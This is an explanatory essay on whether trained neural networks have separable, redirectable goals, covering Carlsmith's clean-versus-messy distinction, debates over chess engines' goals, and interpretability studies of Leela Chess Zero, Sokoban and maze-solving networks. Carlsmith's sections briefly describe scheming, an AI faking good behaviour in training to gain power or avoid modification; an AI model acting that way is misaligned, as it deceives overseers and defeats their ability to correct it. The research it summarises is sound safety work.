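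Alex Turner also expects training to spread an AI's values across many influences on behaviour rather than put them in one central place. Each influence becomes active in the situations where it used to lead to reward. An AI trained to tidy rooms might have one influence that responds to visible trash, another that responds to people's approval and another that steers it away from fragile objects. An engineer who wanted it to make rooms untidy would have to find and change many of these influences, which might conflict in unfamiliar situations.

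Wentworth thinks we can probably rule out a goal spread across separate influences, because it would take up more space than a search with a simple objective. This argument depends on the link between compactness and search that Vendrov disputes. The training task also matters, since an AI that only tidies similar rooms gains little from a general search.

### What clean and messy systems would do differently

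Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, offers a way to turn this dispute into predictions. *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether an AI might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later, which he calls *scheming*. Many discussions of this risk assume that an AI consists of a "goal slot" and a "goal-pursuing engine" (its world model, reasoning and other abilities). Carlsmith calls an AI's goal-directedness *clean* if these two parts are neatly separable, and *messy* if its goals, beliefs, habits and skills are entangled.

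| Situation | Clean | Messy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training or an engineer makes a small change to the goal | all the AI's abilities immediately serve the new goal | habits, tastes and patterns of attention still suit the old goal |
| The AI does a task only as a means to something else | it does the task about as well as an AI that values the task itself | it may do the task worse |
| The surroundings change | it finds new ways to reach the same goal | some of its habits misfire |

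For the second row, Carlsmith gives the example of two equally able people who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the job so he can donate his wages to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals and enjoys doing the work efficiently. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion affects how firmly he handles the animals and how well he can concentrate. Bob can't set his compassion aside just because his plan requires it.

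The third row relates to the *Sphex* wasp, whose name philosophers use for behaviour that looks purposeful but follows a fixed routine. The wasp drags a cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in to inspect. Yudkowsky and Soares recount that the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches while she was inside. She dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, and Fabre could make her repeat this forty times. But in another colony of the same species, a wasp skipped the inspection after two or three repetitions. Carlsmith treats "sphexishness" as a matter of degree and places humans somewhere in the middle.

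Carlsmith expects varied environments to favour explicit reasoning about consequences, and the need for speed in a limited range of environments to favour local habits. A bond trader with good instincts may beat one who reasons through every trade, but then do badly when trading cryptocurrency. The argument between Wentworth and Vendrov is therefore partly about the training environment. Carlsmith expects some messiness to remain even in very advanced AIs, because their computation and experience will still be limited.

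AlphaZero supports his claim in the first row, because its search code would work immediately with new scores but its old policy prior would not. A network that had also learned its search would be even less likely to have a separate part for its goal, unless its training had required it to switch goals.

Carlsmith admits that he isn't fully clear about the distinction. Any computation looks messy at a low enough level, since even the cleanest search consists of small operations that have no goals. He also doesn't find messiness reassuring, because humans are messy and many of them seek power.

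### A goal with no location

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described how the designer of a chess program criticised a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent who knew this could usually expect to chase the queen around the board. Yet no part of the rival program stored anything like the sentence "I should get my queen out early".

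Such a tendency could arise from a formula like Shannon's, which awards 0.1 points for each legal move. A queen can have up to 27 moves from the centre of an open board, so a program with this kind of formula might bring its queen out early even though its programmer never wrote a rule about when to do so. With no rule to delete, the programmer could reduce the mobility term to remove the habit, but that would also change how the program used its rooks and bishops.

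More broadly, Dennett thinks we can reasonably attribute beliefs and intentions to a system when doing so helps us predict it, an approach he calls the *intentional stance*. Mind Hacks' *Dennett on chess and artificial intelligence* (2007) summarises this as treating belief and intention as theories about a creature or machine, not properties of it. Dennett's account of the chess program is less dismissive than that summary may sound. He describes the queen habit as an emergent property of the program's computations, so the designer had noticed something real about the program.

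The example shows that a system can reliably steer towards something that no single part of it represents, but not that every goal is like this. The same program presumably had explicit scores for checkmate, which a programmer could have found and reversed. A trained network could likewise have some goals in an identifiable place and others spread throughout its weights.

### Do chess engines have goals?

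In 2025 several writers argued about whether chess engines want to win, mainly because of what the answer might imply for more capable AI. Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, objects to treating AI systems as agents, holding that goal-oriented behaviour in an AI is "a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency". Commenters asked whether human brains do anything other than compute, and one suggested that Dennett's intentional stance might predict language models better than a description of their design. Training explains where a goal came from but doesn't settle whether the system has it, since animals want food even though evolution produced their hunger.

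The forum post *Chess bots do not have goals* (2025) accepts that a trained chess bot optimises winning, or something close to it, among legal chess moves, but denies that the bot is trying to win in the real world. Its reason is that many different objectives would favour the same legal moves but differ on everything else. The post points out that a trained bot gets no reward for winning and doesn't seek out further games. If its opponent makes an illegal move, it neither claims a win nor starts cheating too. It also doesn't bait weak players into mistakes. Leela's contempt setting comes close to this, but only because a user tells the engine how weak the opponent is.

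For instance, all three of these invented objectives would lead to the same play if somebody else decided how many games took place and recorded the results honestly:

| Objective | Choice among legal moves | If the system could also send messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Win this game by the rules | the strongest move | only plays the game |
| Have the game recorded as a win | the strongest move | might persuade the organiser to record a win |
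| Win as many games as possible | the strongest move | might also ask for more games |

Training on chess positions never tests the last column, so it doesn't favour any of these objectives over the others. It also doesn't reward learning about organisers or messages, which would use up capacity that could improve the network's chess.

The post was partly a response to *The Problem*, an essay on AI risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A MIRI employee who had worked on the essay replied under the post that its chess example was only meant to answer people who think AI can never outperform humans at cognitive tasks or pursue a goal over a long period. The employee had never heard anyone at MIRI claim that enough optimisation would make a chess bot dangerous. In the employee's view, chess systems do pursue goals but are safe because they aren't general, with so few possible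 outputs that people could check them all in advance.

The post's author answered that narrow training matters more than the number of possible outputs. A language model can write anything, but the author thought training it to play chess well would not give it a desire to win, because nothing in the training would reward that desire. At most, it might learn some search routines it could use elsewhere.

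The two also used different definitions. The author counts a system as goal-oriented only if a simple description of its goal predicts what it does, and "trying to win" stops predicting a chess bot's behaviour once we include actions away from the board. The MIRI employee describes the same bot as pursuing a goal within a very small set of actions. They agree about what the bot does but disagree substantively about how goals develop in systems with broader training.

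### Wanting, judged by behaviour

Soares has proposed a definition of wanting that avoids claims about a system's internals. An AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings about that outcome from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. By this standard a chess engine wants checkmate to some extent, because every good reply by its opponent is an obstacle and the engine usually reaches checkmate anyway. But it only overcomes obstacles on the board, and does nothing to prevent somebody from unplugging the computer.

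Soares expects AIs to show more of this behaviour as they get better at long tasks, since they will have to keep returning to the same target when their plans fail. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that a system might be very good at answering the question of which action leads to the most X without wanting X. It might answer equally well if someone then asked about Y. The question serves as the system's goal and can be replaced. The system's success at obtaining X could look the same as that of a system that would pursue X whatever anyone asked.

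A system that steadily pursues a win on the board may or may not have a goal about the world. A professional player may choose the same moves as an engine because they want the prize money, and a scheming AI could choose them because it expected good results to stop its developers from modifying it. Carlsmith notes that AlphaStar would have to be substantially more goal-directed than StarCraft requires in order to scheme, which is a reason to think scheming unlikely in a system trained only on a game. A machine also doesn't automatically acquire its builders' goals. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the engineers who built Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, wanted scientific fame and promotions, while Deep Blue only steered the game on the board.

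We can be confident that Stockfish has no goals about the world because people can read its code, and because its network receives only a description of the board. We could not have learned this from its moves alone.

Behaviour is an even poorer guide to whether a goal has its own part. A dictionary listing the move that Shannon's program would choose in every position would play exactly as the program does, but only the program would have a separate part for the goal, which a programmer could rewrite. Belrose and Pope argue that a system's goal can't change without its behaviour changing in some possible situation. Even if they are right, a complete record of behaviour would at best reveal the goal. It wouldn't show whether the goal had its own part, since the record would be the same for the program and the dictionary.

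Tests in unfamiliar situations can help identify what a system pursues. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues with a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The network learned to go right rather than to collect the coin, and moving the coin in only a couple of percent of the training levels fixed this. The corrected network went to the coin, but it could have been using either a search aimed at coins or a collection of habits about coins and walls.

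To distinguish these possibilities, researchers have to examine the network's internals, and even then they can mistake a correlation for a mechanism. *Searching for Search* discusses a study in which researchers could predict how safe the king was from the activity in AlphaZero's intermediate layers. Their method may have detected something that correlates with king safety, such as the number of pieces on the board. A more direct test is to alter the internal signal and watch how the moves change, but it is hard to alter the network's estimate of king safety without disturbing everything else it computes about the position.

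## Look-ahead inside Leela Chess Zero's network

Without its tree search, Leela Chess Zero processes the position once and plays the move to which its network gives the highest probability. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, report that one version reached a rating above 2600 this way on the chess site Lichess. They wanted to know whether the network works out future moves during that single pass. They distinguish *look-ahead*, working out future moves along one line of play, from *search*, which compares several lines.

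### Strength without outside search

A network's rating can't show whether it looks ahead. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer on 15.3 billion examples, each pairing a position and a legal move with Stockfish 16's estimate of the win chance after that move. To play, their program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest estimate. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs.

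Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Ratings against humans and programs may not be comparable, programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely, and humans tend to resign lost games that the network might have failed to finish. When several moves all lead to a nearly certain win, the network gives them similar estimates and may switch between plans without completing any. The researchers therefore let Stockfish choose among the top five moves whenever all five had an estimated chance of winning above 99%. *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search* pointed out such workarounds and stressed that the network had learned by imitating Stockfish's scores rather than by watching strong games. After the researchers replied with unpublished results, the post was updated to accept the rating.

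Even an undisputed rating would measure only how well the network predicts the results of a search. Ruoss and colleagues note that a transformer could carry out successive steps of a search in successive layers, and their networks improved with depth up to about 16 layers. But extra layers could also help a network recognise more complicated patterns, so researchers have to examine its internal computations to tell whether it is searching.

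### How to disturb a future move

Jenner and colleagues studied a version of Leela that is a transformer with 15 layers. It keeps a separate list of numbers, called *activations*, for each of the 64 squares, and every layer updates all the lists. At the end, a move's probability depends on the lists for two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. The researchers guessed that the network might also store future moves in the lists for the squares those moves involve.

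"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles with a single winning move. It discarded the puzzles that a weaker Leela network could solve, because simple patterns might be enough for those, and kept the rest only if the stronger network solved them. This left 22,500 puzzles in which look-ahead was especially likely, so the results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games. The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% in the original set. The look-ahead effects were weaker in the other 17%.

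Their main technique, *activation patching*, measures whether the network needs the information stored in a particular place:

1. Run the network on the original position.
2. Make a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, and run the network again.
3. Return to the original position, but at one square in one layer, replace the activations with those from the changed board.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and measure how much less likely the winning move has become.

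The researchers chose board changes that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. Shallow pattern matching would probably not be enough to show why these changes matter.

### One puzzle, three squares

In one puzzle, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The changed board differs from the original on h6.

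In an early layer, patching h6 has the largest effect, as expected, since the two boards differ there. In the late layers, the most important square is g6, where the knight is about to land. In between, it is h4, although no piece will move there until White's second move.

The same sequence appears across the whole set of puzzles. The rook move is the third, counting each player's moves separately. Patching the third move's destination in layer 10 has an average effect equivalent to cutting the winning move's probability from 50% to 13%. For the most sensitive square apart from the first move's destination and the square where the boards differ, the equivalent cut is from 50% to about 37%.

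Patching the destination of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse.

### How information travels between squares

An *attention head* is a component of a transformer layer that copies information between positions, which in Leela are squares. For each pair of squares, one number sets how much information the head copies from the first to the second, so each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers. Head L12H12 often copies information from the third move's destination to the first move's (h4 to g6 in the example). Jenner and colleagues set the number for that pair to zero, and in more than a tenth of the puzzles the effect was at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other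 4,095 numbers to zero had much less effect.

The researchers also found that 78 of the network's 360 attention heads follow the movements of a knight, bishop or rook. If the third move is a rook move, the rook heads could help the network work out what the rook would attack from its new square. The researchers blocked these heads from carrying information out of that square, except back to the square the rook came from. In 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions, this again had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

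Finally, they trained a *probe*, a small separate network, to predict a particular fact from the activations. Given the first move's destination, the probe identified the third move's destination 92% of the time. The same kind of probe was right only 15% of the time on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself. A probe can find information that the network never uses, but the patching results show that disturbing the same square changes the network's choice.

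### Longer lines and a second line

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves of a line. Probes predicted the seventh move's destination with low accuracy, though better than on a random network, and Cruz thinks this is close to the limit. L12H12 also carries information back from the fifth and seventh moves when the squares follow a similar pattern. This suggests the network reuses part of its method at different distances.

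The method also depends heavily on the type of puzzle. L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures on the square the first move went to and the third move goes to a different one. In three-move puzzles where the opponent replies on a different square from the first move, patching any single head has little effect. L12H12 is also more important in lines that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, is more active in lines that don't. Some of the look-ahead machinery therefore seems specialised for particular outcomes, which would make it harder to redirect.

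To test whether the network considers more than one line, Cruz selected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, to which the network gave roughly equal probability. Disturbing the third move of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. We would expect this if the network were weighing both lines, whereas Jenner and colleagues tested only single lines. However, the effects were smaller than in puzzles with one good line, and the two first moves compete for probability anyway, because the probabilities of all moves add up to one.

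Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, examined BT4, a newer Leela network. They broke its computation into *features*, signals that often have a recognisable meaning, such as "squares this bishop can reach". For each of the two most likely moves in a position, they found the 100 features that most influenced its probability. On average, the two sets shared about 13 features. When the network strongly preferred one move, they shared about 3.

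BT4 thus appears to assess its main candidates separately and at the same time. Its design encourages this, because each move's score comes from the squares where the move starts and ends. But assessing moves separately doesn't require search, since a network could also score each move by how promising it looks, without working out replies.

### Procedure or pattern?

*Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a forum post replying to Jenner and colleagues, disputes their interpretation. The network could have learned that a knight sacrifice on g6 often goes together with a rook move to h4, and could recognise the combination as a whole. It would then represent the rook move and need that information to choose the sacrifice, without having worked out the position in between. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern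 matching.

A mistake by BT4 shows that it doesn't reliably check even one move ahead. Lin and colleagues describe a position where White can checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of only 29%, less than the 36% it gave a pawn capture. When the researchers removed White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate, the probability rose to 92%. A program that tried every legal move and tested for checkmate would have found the mate with or without that pawn.

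A network can also favor the winning move in an earlier layer but output a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 puzzles where this happened in Jenner's network. They computed move probabilities after every layer by passing that layer's activations to the network's policy output. Patching, blocking L12H12 and probing gave results similar to those on solved puzzles, so the look-ahead apparently still worked.

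Most of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and in 68% of them the network chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues found that the late layers increasingly favour king safety and defence against threats. When they altered the activations in layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the abandoned puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 that it had failed before and fail 129 that it had solved.

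When the researchers ran Leela's self-play search on the abandoned puzzles, an average of 93% of its visits went to the right move. Training on these positions would therefore have taught the network to play that move, so the caution doesn't come from the training objective. The researchers think the late layers learned a preference for safety that works in ordinary games but fails in these rare positions.

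This complicates any plan to redirect a network through its look-ahead, because even if the redirection worked perfectly, later layers could still choose a move for other reasons. The experiment also shows that a simple edit can change the network's preferences, but the edit changed only its style of play. Success was still judged by whether the network found the winning move.

### Testing for a replaceable objective

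In a forum post also titled *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, one of the paper's researchers called the results "only mildly useful for AI safety". Retargeting the network would require a general look-ahead procedure, a separate evaluation that the procedure consults, and a successful change to that evaluation. None of these experiments has shown any of the three. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) does adjust a small Leela network on three kinds of tactical puzzle, but it rewards the network for the puzzle's correct move, so winning remains the objective.

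To test for a general procedure, researchers could build puzzles with combinations of pieces that almost never occur in games, such as five knights on each side. They would match these with ordinary puzzles of the same length and number of legal moves. All the puzzles would end in checkmate, so that the final position needs no subtle judgement. A network using a general procedure should solve both sets about equally well, while one relying on stored patterns should be much less accurate on the unfamiliar set, even when the line is only three moves long.

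A test for a separate evaluation could start with Cruz's puzzles, where two lines are about equally attractive. Researchers would look for an internal signal that depends on whether the first line ends well. They could compare pairs of boards where that line has the same moves but leads to a won position on one board and a lost position on the other. If the evaluation is separate, copying the signal from the lost board into the run on the won board should make the network switch to the second line, while a probe should still find the same later moves for the first line.

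If one such signal worked for checkmates, captured queens and promoted pawns alike, it would be acting as an evaluation function. If each outcome needed its own edit, the evaluation would be spread across many tactical patterns. The separate heads for checkmates and other lines are some reason to expect the second case. Lin and colleagues did find features in layer 14 that become active across the whole board when BT4 predicts a very good or very bad result. But these features describe the present position rather than the end of a particular line, and they appear after most of the information about a move has reached that move's squares.

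Stalemate=win, the variant in which forcing stalemate counts as a win, would be a good test of a changed objective because the legal moves stay the same. Researchers would first adjust the network's activations until it always gave stalemate when it could do so in one move. They would then test the network, without further adjustment, in positions where stalemate was three moves away. In one such position, White has a king on d6 and a pawn on e6, Black has a king on d8, and it is White's move. In ordinary chess, all five of White's legal moves lead to a draw with best play. In Stalemate=win, White can win by advancing the pawn to e7 with check. If Black's king goes to e8, White gives stalemate by moving the king to e6. If Black's king goes to c8, White promotes the pawn to a queen.

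| What the adjustment changed | Stalemate in one move | Stalemate in three moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a habit of playing stalemating moves | the network gives stalemate | its preferences stay the same |
| an evaluation that the look-ahead consults | the network gives stalemate | the pawn move becomes more likely, and a probe finds the king move to e6 |

The comparison would need many positions and the unadjusted network as a baseline, because that network might already favour the pawn move in this position. Researchers should also read the move rankings at earlier layers. If those layers favoured the pawn move but the final output didn't, the look-ahead would have followed the new objective and the late layers would have overridden its result.

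## Sokoban and maze networks redirected by editing their activations

Researchers can follow a network's plans more easily in the puzzle Sokoban than in chess, because Sokoban has no opponent and a plan is mostly a set of routes on the board. The player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

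### Extra time to think

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network to play Sokoban without giving it planning code or a model of the rules. It learned only from rewards, which were 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off, and a small penalty for every step. The network is *recurrent*, so it carries activations over from one step of the game to the next. It has three layers and runs them three times before each move.

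After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of ordinary test levels. Another design, with built-in simulation of future moves, solved 84%. When Guez and colleagues made the trained network wait for up to ten steps at the start of each level, its success on harder levels rose by about 5%. Waiting didn't help a simpler recurrent network.

We would expect a planner to improve with extra time, but a network could also improve for other reasons. For example, it may need several updates to pass information from one side of the board to the other. Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour, so their results don't show what the network computes during the extra time.

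In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network of the same design and examined the levels it solved only with extra time. Without that time, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early. The player also sometimes walked in a circle early in a level, although every step reduced its reward. Forcing the network to wait for six steps removed about 75% of these circles, so they probably gave it time to compute.

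### Reading a plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict two things about each square from the network's activations at that square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either prediction can also be "never". Across the whole board, the predictions formed connected routes, many of them from a box to a target. In some levels, the network first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one.

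To test whether these routes controlled the network's moves, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short one. They then edited its activations as follows:

1. On squares along the short route, they added the probe's pattern for "never" at every step.
2. On one square at the start of the long route, they added the pattern for the direction that leads along it, until the player or box had passed.
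3. They left the network to work out the rest of the route.

An edit counted as a success only if the network solved the level by the long route. Each figure below covers 200 levels, which the researchers made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. For the control, they used patterns from probes with random weights, scaled to a similar size.

| Edited layer | Player's route, trained probe | Player's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
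| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results of the random edits varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. Some of these edits probably worked by disrupting the short route, which left only the long one. The trained probes still did much better in every layer.

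These levels were simple, and three of the four boxes in the box-route levels started next to their targets. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues used standard hard levels, where they needed a more precise edit than adding a fixed pattern. If h is the list of activations, p is the probe's list of weights for a direction, and α is the output they want from the probe, the edited activations are

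h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

This is the smallest change that raises the probe's output to α. If α is 30, the edit raises an output of 4 by 26 and leaves an output above 30 unchanged.

On average, 49.3% of edits to a box's direction changed the move as intended. The figure rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without an obvious deadlock. The network seemed to follow an edit only when the push didn't lead to such a deadlock. If the researchers stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

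Both observations suggest that the edits changed the plan but not the goal. In Bush's levels, the network took a worse route but still put the boxes on the targets.

Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to edit the network's choice of its next target, which is closer to editing a goal. This changed the network's behaviour as intended in only 4.6% of cases on average, and 13.2% at best. The probe they used for this edit also predicted the next target poorly, with an F1 score of 54.3, compared with 86.4 for the probe that predicted box directions. (F1 combines missed and false predictions into one score out of 100.) The network may therefore represent its choice of target in a form that this probe couldn't detect.

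### How the network builds and compares routes

A year later, several of the same researchers found a simpler way to read the plans. The network's activations form 96 *channels*, each a map with one number for every square. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that 59 of these channels hold routes. One is active on the squares from which the player will push a box to the right. When the researchers erased what the route channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen route channels lowered it by 41.3%.

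Because the channels could be read directly, the researchers could trace the weights that connect them. They describe a process with four parts:

- Starting: the network activates squares next to boxes and targets.
- Extending: some weights lengthen each route by a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights for going straight are stronger than those for turning.
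- Pruning: walls produce negative numbers, and the extending weights carry these back along a route that has hit a wall. This erases part of the route and lets another one grow.
- Choosing: on each square, the channels for different directions suppress one another until the strongest is left.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the last two parts by interfering with them. In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared at first and one soon disappeared. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. In another level, they turned the negative numbers near a wall into positive ones, and the network produced a route through the wall. In a larger sample, the same change prevented pruning in 85.1% of cases for channels that store moves far in the future and 48.9% for those that store nearer moves.

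Four other networks, trained from different random weights, developed similar structures. The description doesn't yet explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan.

### Is there a value function?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues did not find a value for each plan in the network's activations and concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search explicitly. The 2025 study examined the same network and proposed that the strength of a route's activations acts as its value. Targets strengthen a route, obstacles weaken it, and the network takes the strongest route.

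This value differs from the training reward, which subtracts 0.1 points for each step and so favors shorter routes. The researchers found no sign that the activations measure length. The network still usually takes the shorter route, because it completes that route first. If each update adds one square at each end of a route, for example, a route of 7 pushes is complete after four updates and a route of 13 pushes after seven.

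To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network two partly completed routes of these lengths, each missing two squares. It chose the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The preference for short routes therefore comes from the speed at which routes grow, and there is no measure of length whose sign a programmer could reverse to make the network favour long ones.

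Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer and say it settles whether such AI agents exist. The evidence for search is good, since the network produces competing routes, removes impossible ones and selects among the rest. But the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* also requires an explicitly represented objective. The strength of a route influences the network's choice but doesn't measure what the training rewarded, and the network's preference also depends partly on timing. Whether this counts as an explicit objective depends on how strictly we read the definition.

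### What a new objective could keep

The network's parts correspond roughly to those of a game engine, but they are less separate:

| Part of an engine | Closest counterpart in the Sokoban network | If the objective changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World model | weights that extend a route by one push, and negative numbers at walls | mostly still correct |
| Heuristics | starting routes at boxes and targets, and going straight before turning | partly unsuitable |
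| Value function | the strength of a route | would need changing, but isn't in one place |
| Comparison of options | suppression between directions | still useful |

The last column is an inference, because the experiments didn't give the network a new objective. The easiest case to predict is an objective of putting the boxes on different squares. Someone could set it by drawing the targets on those squares in the network's input, and the routes would start from there. Training already included targets in many positions, so this would resemble entering a different komi in KataGo.

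Redirecting the network to push every box into a corner, whether or not the corner has a target, would be harder. The extending weights could still draw routes across the board, but no route would start at an empty corner and extend backwards from it. The network's tendency to avoid deadlocks would also work against the new objective, since a box in an empty corner is a deadlock in ordinary Sokoban. A programmer would have to find and change both the mechanism that starts routes and the one that avoids deadlocks, and perhaps others that nobody has identified.

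The researchers did make the network better at its old objective by editing its weights. It had trained only on 10×10 boards, and on much larger ones its routes faded before they were complete. Strengthening the weights that maintain and extend routes let it solve a level on a 40×40 board, but strengthening them too much could trap the plan in a loop.

### A mouse that goes where the cheese seems to be

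In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) came closer to changing a network's target. They studied a network that moves a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues, who also ran the coin experiment, had trained it on mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 region.

When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the two routes divided. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. The researchers could predict the outcome with 82.4% accuracy from three distances in each maze.

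The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped to predict the mouse's choice even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps, although only the steps should matter to a mouse that has to walk round walls. Visual closeness to the cheese apparently made the network more likely to pursue it. This fits the view of Alex Turner, who supervised the study, that training produces several influences that become active in different situations.

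About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 map of the maze. The researchers looked through them and found 11 that were active where the cheese was. They then replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carry the cheese's location, but they also carry other information.

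Next, they changed just one of the 32,768 activations at that point in the network. They set the activation for a chosen square in one of the 11 channels to 5.5, and the mouse often went towards that square and ignored the real cheese.

To measure how well such edits worked, the researchers removed the cheese and chose each square of a maze in turn. They multiplied the probabilities of the n correct moves from the start to the chosen square and took the nth root:

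score = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

On mazes of 13×13 squares, the average score was 0.647 for editing one channel and 0.695 for editing all 11. The score reflects the probability of each step along a route, not how often the mouse arrives. If a ten-step route has a score of 0.7, the mouse has about a 3% chance (0.7¹⁰) of following it without a wrong move. A mouse that makes a wrong move may still turn back and arrive, so the arrival rate could be much higher.

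The edits worked less well in larger mazes and on squares far from the path to the top right. When the researchers copied activations from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right instead. Putting real cheese on a square attracted the mouse more reliably than any of the edits did, so the network must also get information about the cheese through other channels.

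### Cheese, corners and avoidance

Mini and colleagues also made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese. They ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, took the difference between the two sets of activations, and subtracted that difference from the network's activations while the mouse was in the maze. In most of the examples they examined, the mouse behaved as if the cheese were hidden. The edit also worked in other mazes, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the original maze.

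The researchers built a similar pattern for the top-right corner, using a version of the maze with a path that reached further up. Adding it drew the mouse towards the corner. They suggest it raises the priority of going there, but it may instead make the network represent the corner as easier to reach.

Adding the cheese pattern didn't make the mouse more likely to go to the cheese, and subtracting the corner pattern didn't make it less likely to go to the corner. The edits also didn't produce a mouse that avoids cheese. Such a mouse would take a detour around the cheese, whereas one that can't see it will sometimes walk into it.

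The study describes the network's goals as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". The experiments with single activations support "retargetable" in a limited sense. They changed where the network located the cheese, and the mouse went there because it was still attracted to cheese. Moving the cheese itself redirects the mouse more reliably.

This did not require finding a search in the network, or even showing that it contained one. Whatever turned the cheese's location into moves also worked with a false location. Anyone who only needs to redirect behaviour may therefore sometimes be able to skip that step of Wentworth's proposal. However, this works only when the new target is something the network already pursues, changed in a detail such as location.

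### What would count as retargeting

A small Sokoban level can separate three kinds of edit. In this invented level, P is the player, B is a box that already stands on its target in a doorway, X is an empty square and # is a wall:

```
# # # # # # #
# # # . . . #
# P B . . X #
# # # . . . #
# # # # # # #
```

Sokoban normally ends when every box is on a target, so suppose that the game continues. An unedited network that pursues its training objective has no reason to move the box. The edits should have these effects:

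| What the edit changes | What the player should do | Where the box ends up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The plan, until the box is two squares from the doorway | push the box right twice, walk round it and push it back | in the doorway |
| The perceived target, from the doorway to X | push the box right three times | on X |
| The objective, to having the player stand on X | push the box right twice and walk round it to X | next to X |

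The edits also differ in how much the researcher has to know. Changing a plan requires knowing at least part of the new route, while changing a perceived target requires knowing only the location. An edit to the objective should need only a description of success, and the network should then compute a suitable plan for each level.

Wentworth's proposal allows engineers to redirect a search by setting its input. The Sokoban network does appear to search, so moving its perceived target could be a narrow form of retargeting if it worked reliably. But the proposal is meant to aim a search at concepts such as human values, which a network may represent without ever having pursued. A convincing test would need an objective that training never rewarded, such as having the player stand on X. Training even penalised a push needed to reach X, because that push moves the box off its target.

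Researchers would have to use the same editing method in many unfamiliar levels, without working out the moves themselves. They could compare the results with random edits of the same size and with a network trained for the new objective. Extra waiting time should also help, as it does in ordinary Sokoban. If it did, that would suggest the network's planning now served the new objective.

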